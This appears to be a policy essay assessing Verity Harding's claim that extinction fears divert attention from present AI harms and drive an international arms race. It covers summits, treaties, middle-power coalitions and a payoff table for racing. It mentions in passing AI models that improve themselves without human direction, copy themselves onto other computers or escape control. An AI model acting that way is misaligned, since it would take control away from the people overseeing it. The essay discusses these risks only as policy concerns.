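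This is the strongest evidence for Harding's claim in the British record, because ministers explicitly took bias, a present harm, off the institute's list. But they told the institute to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not extinction. The crimes included fraud and child sexual abuse images, and people are already using AI for both. The change fits her later complaint about national security better than her 2023 complaint about extinction. The institute may also have given bias little attention before the change, since its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security "from the start".

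Loss of control has since returned to the top of British politics. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September 2026 that Britain could be an "honest broker" for global standards on frontier AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). On 30 November he warned MPs of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He wants countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Read literally, that principle would also protect someone whose benefits stop because of a score that no official can overrule. Whether it does in practice will depend on anyone applying it to welfare offices as well as to laboratories.

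### Can the same work protect people from both?

People who worry about catastrophe have mostly responded to the argument Harding shares with others. Her own version received one comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, on a post with excerpts from her essay.

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. In their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), they said the most common objection they had heard was that it distracts from present harms. They answer that present harms and extinction have some of the same causes. One is that engineers can't reliably make AI do what they intend. An American health system wanted an algorithm to give care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm measured need by past spending. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. This is a small-scale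 version of the paper-clip problem, because the algorithm did well on its measure without doing what people wanted.

Competition is another shared cause, because it rewards companies for releasing systems before checking them properly. Brauner and Chan propose four remedies that they think would help with both problems: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social impacts. They want much more public funding for researchers outside industry. Harding wants that too, so they disagree less about what to do than the quarrel suggests, although her worry is how funders divide the money they already have.

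Present harms and extinction risk share some causes, but work on one doesn't always help with the other. A police force that uses face recognition to follow protesters may have a system that works exactly as intended, and better alignment research would not make it less harmful. Auditors who can tell whether a model might copy itself onto other computers are unlikely to be the right people to examine a welfare score. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

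In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) responds to *Nature*'s editors, who told readers in June 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. As a very crude guide, he says that a risk to the whole species should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which is about one in ten million. The 0.01% risk that Harding was content to leave to people with a passion for the subject is a thousand times higher.

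Price's rule covers when to take a risk seriously, not how much a funder should spend on it. He grants that time and money are finite and someone has to choose. But he thinks this is a reason to study present and future risks together, since separate specialists may duplicate each other's work or miss connections between the risks.

Häggström adds that he had expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics. He thinks the real disagreement is about whether the danger exists. If it doesn't, money spent on it is wasted even when it takes nothing from anyone else. If it does, a funder might be right to move the 30. Bristow and colleagues similarly trace the dispute over whether resources are zero-sum to disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is.

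Brookings came close to Harding's position in July 2025, advising policymakers and researchers to give most of their time to urgent harms while resources were limited. It based that advice on a forecast, having seen "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic has since made that forecast outdated. Waiting was reasonable if there was plenty of time, but there now seems to be much less.

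The AlgorithmWatch paper's argument is less likely to become outdated, because it doesn't depend on slow progress. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future harms could in theory support each other. They say this stops being true once funders multiply small probabilities by endless future generations, because no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh the result. This is a strong objection to funders who apply that arithmetic consistently, but few do. Effective altruists, for example, still buy mosquito nets. The 0.01% argument also works without counting future generations.

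Loi and colleagues also describe a route to disaster that they think longtermists neglect. They argue that human rights violations weaken democracy, and that weak democracies fail to cooperate, which leaves them unable to deal with a threat to everyone. They admit that the argument needs more research. But if it is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk, and a funder who moved the 30 could make extinction more likely.

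In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan proposed a way of dividing the debate that doesn't follow the split between extinction and present harms. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously what slows its effects, such as laws, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. They think that many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, see only the power, while defenders of existing institutions see only the obstacles. They are starting a research organisation for people who see both, so they have an interest in finding that quadrant empty.

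Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and dangerous models to be widely available. They therefore want a range of defences, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of them. A hospital that can keep treating patients after an attack on its computers is safer whether the attacker is a criminal gang or an AI that has escaped control. Spending on that hospital wouldn't belong clearly to either of Harding's two budgets. It also wouldn't help a person refused a loan because of a postcode, since checking the lender's model would still need separate funding.

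## Does fear of catastrophe narrow democratic choice and cooperation between states?

Harding also objects to extinction talk because she thinks treating AI as a lethal weapon concentrates power in a few companies and governments and makes it harder for countries to work together. In her 2024 book, *AI Needs You*, she looked for a more democratic way to govern a powerful technology.

### The case in *AI Needs You*

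Harding starts from the idea that all technology is political. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, her summary of the book, she explains that politics and culture decide whose research gets funded and how a society receives and regulates the results. Voters can therefore help decide what AI is for. Harding is happy for AI to recommend a TV show, for example, but an AI doctor or lawyer would make her much more nervous. People can make such judgements without knowing how to train a model.

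According to the publisher's description of *AI Needs You*, Harding rejects a "dominant narrative" that compares AI's arrival to that of the atomic bomb. She looks instead at space, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the early internet. The law professor Simon Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, examined all three histories in a review essay, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025).

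Harding's account of space exploration ends with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and others agreed that exploring space was "the province of all mankind". She credits Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson with balancing national defence against cooperation.

Harding finds IVF the closest parallel to AI because it also made people worry about corporate influence, an unknown future and what it means to be human. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England in 1978. Four years later Margaret Thatcher's government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into what the law should allow. Warnock's committee recommended licences for embryo research and a ban on experiments more than fourteen days after fertilisation, and Parliament made both law in 1990.

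Harding admires ICANN, the organisation that coordinates website names and addresses. She describes its work as "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms trying to make things work".

In an endorsement on the publisher's page for *AI Needs You*, the economist Jason Furman contrasted the book with the "extreme alternatives of doomerism and blind optimism". But the book's three histories can't refute the fear of extinction. Rockets, embryos and websites have no goals of their own, so their histories can show that politicians are able to set limits, but not whether a superintelligent system would stay within them.

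Chesterman calls Harding's cases "curious examples" for a book about public participation, noting that Elon Musk now dominates the American space programme, reproductive rights bitterly divide American voters, and the open internet helped surveillance tools spread. The point about reproductive rights is a little unfair, since American arguments about abortion don't show that Warnock's inquiry failed in Britain.

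He is more persuasive about power. He argues that ordinary users can't make AI companies behave well, much as they want to, and that the companies would lose money if they restrained themselves. He also notices that much of Harding's story depends on exceptional leaders, such as the three presidents, Warnock, Thatcher and Al Gore, which is awkward for a book that asks the public to get involved.

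### How good a model is the Outer Space Treaty?

Harding returns most often to the example of the space treaty. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that, in her 2026 essay on the arms race, she urges policymakers to compare AI with the space race. She thinks the space race shows how diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into a system of rules.

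But the treaty was partly a nuclear arms-control agreement, since it bans countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, which damaged several satellites and put out street lights in Hawaii. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. The next year the superpowers set up a hotline, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and in space, and supported a UN resolution against putting them in orbit. The 1967 treaty made the ban on orbital weapons binding.

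Harding acknowledges that the threat of nuclear war was "all too real" at the time, and finds it hopeful that the two sides cooperated anyway. But they are at least as likely to have cooperated partly because of the threat. If so, her favourite example is evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe hinders diplomacy.

Signing the treaty also required neither side to give up much. Neither badly needed bombs in orbit, because missiles on land and in submarines worked better. The treaty allows missiles to pass through space on their way to a target, and both sides went on building them. Scientists likewise gave up little under the fourteen-day rule, because until 2016 they couldn't keep human embryos alive in a laboratory for anywhere near that long. AI companies, by contrast, already make a lot of money from the systems that governments would have to restrict.

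Both examples suggest that limits are easiest to agree on before anyone can cross them, or before many people want to. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on superintelligence, agreed before anyone can build it, and many people who fear extinction are asking for one. They have less time than Warnock did. Britain passed its law twelve years after Louise Brown's birth.

Chesterman agrees with Harding, on practical grounds, that the bomb is a poor model for AI. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials found in particular places, while "AI" covers a huge range of techniques. Atomic bombs are also expensive to build and hard to hide, and he expects AI weapons to be neither. His argument is convincing for small models, which run on ordinary computers, but less so for the most powerful ones, which are trained in enormous data centres with specialised chips.

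The space race can be used to argue for competition as well as diplomacy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in a Lawfare article, says America and its allies must win the AI race, just like "we won the space race". A change of metaphor may therefore not change much policy, since the White House draws on the Moon landing rather than the treaty Harding emphasises.

### The forecast that failed

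In her December 2024 WIRED article, Harding wrote that talk of extinction, including comparisons between AI and nuclear war or pandemics, had clouded political leaders' judgement. She said it had also helped push them towards AI nationalism, in which each country treats AI as a battle to win.

One of her examples was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which she described as an American ban on semiconductor exports. But the act mainly provides subsidies, with more than $50 billion for making and researching chips in the United States. The Commerce Department limited sales of advanced chips to China through separate rules in October 2022. Her mistake doesn't undermine her point about nationalism, since companies that took the subsidies had to accept limits on expanding in China.

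The dates are a bigger problem. The act and the export rules came before ChatGPT and the 2023 comparisons with nuclear war and pandemics. The earlier wave of alarm that Harding remembers had died down by 2018. Fear of extinction is therefore unlikely to have started the rivalry, though it may have made it worse.

Harding predicted that leaders would turn back to diplomacy in 2025, and she expected the AI summit in Paris that February to be part of the change. The organisers did shift the focus away from catastrophe. They named it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, and they gave more space to jobs and the public interest. But the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked heavy regulation in his speech, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. About sixty countries signed, including China.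 IGP (2025), a research group on internet governance, wrote in its review of the year that nations had retreated to "AI nationalism" in Paris.

The Bletchley and Paris summits count against Harding's theory as well as her forecast. The United States and China signed the same declaration at Bletchley, when talk of catastrophe was near its height, but not in Paris, when there was much less of it. Two summits are a tiny sample, and Donald Trump's return to office explains a lot of the difference. But if fear of catastrophe were the main obstacle to cooperation, Paris should have gone better than Bletchley.

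By the summer of 2026 Harding was much gloomier. Khalili reports that she sees the Trump administration's nationalist language, and its attempt to impose export controls on American models, as evidence that a worst case is taking shape. The worst case she describes in the interview includes "excessive government control", less safe AI and "vassal states" that have to choose a superpower, but not extinction.

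### Which fears lead to a race?

Harding blames two forces for the arms race, and there is good evidence for one of them, the use of China as an argument against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had called Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. Andreessen is one of the fiercest critics of people who fear extinction, so arms-race framing could spread without their help.

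Opponents of regulation also provide the clearest case of talk about an AI race with China threatening democratic choice. Lawfare describes how supporters of a moratorium on American states' AI laws appealed to that race. A moratorium would have stopped state legislatures from protecting their residents from biased hiring software and dangerous models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year version from a budget bill.

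The other force, sincere belief that AI is dangerous, combines the fear that nobody will be able to control very capable AI with the fear that the wrong country will control it. A 2023 TIME article pointed out that somebody can win a classic arms race, but that the winner of an AI race "may be advanced AI itself". *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) likewise argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a country that cares only about itself.

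A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose two countries can each race or go slowly. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 5. A country that races alone always wins. But each country that races increases the chance of an AI that nobody can control, which would subtract 100 from each country's payoff.

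| You | Your rival | Your expected result if each racer adds 1% | If each racer adds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | Goes slowly | 5 | 5 |
| Race | Goes slowly | 8.9 | −1 |
| Go slowly | Races | −1 | −10 |
| Race | Races | 2.9 | −16 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off going slowly, as in a classic arms race. If the risk is 10%, a state does better by going slowly whatever its rival does, so a leader who believes the danger is that high has a selfish reason to hold back.

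Now suppose that losing to your rival would be a disaster worth −50. Racing becomes the better choice again, even at 10%. Against a rival who races, for example, you can expect −36 if you race too and −55 if you don't. Harding is right that sincere alarm can feed a race, but this is mostly true of fear of the other side, since fear of losing control is a reason to slow down.

The heads of the leading laboratories seem to hold both fears at once, since several of them signed the extinction statement and kept building AI. Harding complains that their talk of an arms race implies "that only we have the answer". That is a fair criticism of a company that warns about AI and then asks governments to trust it with the solution, but it is less fair to the people behind the 2023 pause letter, who said that decisions about such systems should not be left to unelected technology leaders.

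In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes a position between the two. He thinks governments should take Anthropic's warning about AI seriously, but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

### A coalition of middle powers

In 2024 Harding said there was "some truth" in the story of an AI arms race, according to The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI*. In her essay for *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (WIRED's interview calls it *Reframing the AI Arms Race*), she argues that competition between countries is inevitable but that calling it an arms race makes it worse. Nobody knows where the finish line is, so the only rule becomes "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up", as Computer Weekly quotes her.

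Her fellow contributors to the anthology take different approaches to the subject. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competition as firmly as real strategic need can. Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, uses Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence when they are complacent about new technology. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, who were France's envoys for the Paris summit, reject the framing of AI as a race altogether.

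Harding calls the framing a "self-fulfilling prophecy". This is plausible but hard to test, because politicians who stopped saying "arms race" would still face a rival that was spending heavily on AI. Chatham House says that competition between the United States and China has brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill.

Harding proposes a coalition for smaller countries. When Khalili asked what it would achieve, she suggested a group of Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK. India would bring scale, the UK talent and start-ups, and Canada critical minerals. Together they could bargain with the superpowers instead of siding with one of them.

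The case for this rests on how many countries it takes to make AI. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Liu, a researcher on Harding's project, points out that every maker of advanced AI chips needs machines from the Dutch company ASML. Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon for China. A country that controls a step like this has influence far out of proportion to its size.

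But countries can lose that influence by using it. Liu describes how South Korea built up its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to it in 2019. Both countries are in Harding's proposed group, so its members would have to trust each other more than they sometimes have. Her list is only an example, but it omits the Netherlands, which perhaps has the most influence of all.

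Money is another obstacle. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American technology companies together expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI. It concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match this, and advises them to concentrate on critical uses where security and control matter more than cost. A coalition could insist on safe AI in its own hospitals and power stations, but it would have much less say over what American laboratories train.

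Harding's colleague Aleksei Turobov thinks there is already more cooperation than Western governments notice. For *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), he drew on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union, NATO and the G20. He found that the bodies' priorities were converging on matters such as accountability, data protection and jobs, even where their methods differed. For example, the Asia-Pacific group APEC wants human officials to authorise important uses of AI, while the south-east Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them.

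Agreeing on a document is much easier than acting on one. Turobov's finding also both supports and weakens Harding's case, because if all these bodies were moving closer together during the supposed arms race, the framing has done less harm to cooperation than she fears. He answers that the framing mainly harms Western governments, which are missing the chance to shape the rules.

### Can fear of catastrophe bring states together?

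The obvious reply to Harding is that fear has produced cooperation before. The agreements of 1963 came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1968 governments signed a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Washington and Moscow could make these agreements without trusting each other, as long as both believed the alternative was worse.

Fear doesn't always lead states to cooperate, though. Chesterman discusses the historian Waqar Zaidi's work on failed attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. Even after Hiroshima, governments couldn't agree on who should control the bomb.

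People who compare AI to the Cold War draw different lessons from it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and uses Cold War history to argue for détente and arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) also start from AI's power to strengthen a state, but they reject arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. The comparison with nuclear weapons therefore leaves leaders more options than Harding suggests, including the one she wants.

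November 2026 was a better test, because governments had become much more worried about losing control of AI. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the letter, in which the institute warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that how far this would go was "highly uncertain".

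The same day, the Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Under a different prime minister, Britain had refused to sign the much milder Paris statement. Fear of losing control seems to have made the British government keener on cooperation, the opposite of what one would expect from Harding's argument. The plan also includes beneficial uses, so the fear hasn't displaced every other goal.

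A week earlier, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Such a framework would give a say to the many countries that have no part in existing agreements. Chesterman cites a UN finding that more than a hundred countries had joined none of the main efforts to govern AI, while the seven rich democracies of the G7 had joined all of them.

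Only the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security had signatures by the end of the month. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France and Canada signed, so the group looks a little like Harding's coalition of middle powers, although concern about safety brought it together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

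These three efforts support the reply to Harding only in part. Fear of catastrophe has clearly made some leaders want to cooperate, but it hasn't yet persuaded the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Burnham will face the same difficulty in 2027. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead efforts to agree global safeguards against loss of control, but only if it persuades the United States and China to join.
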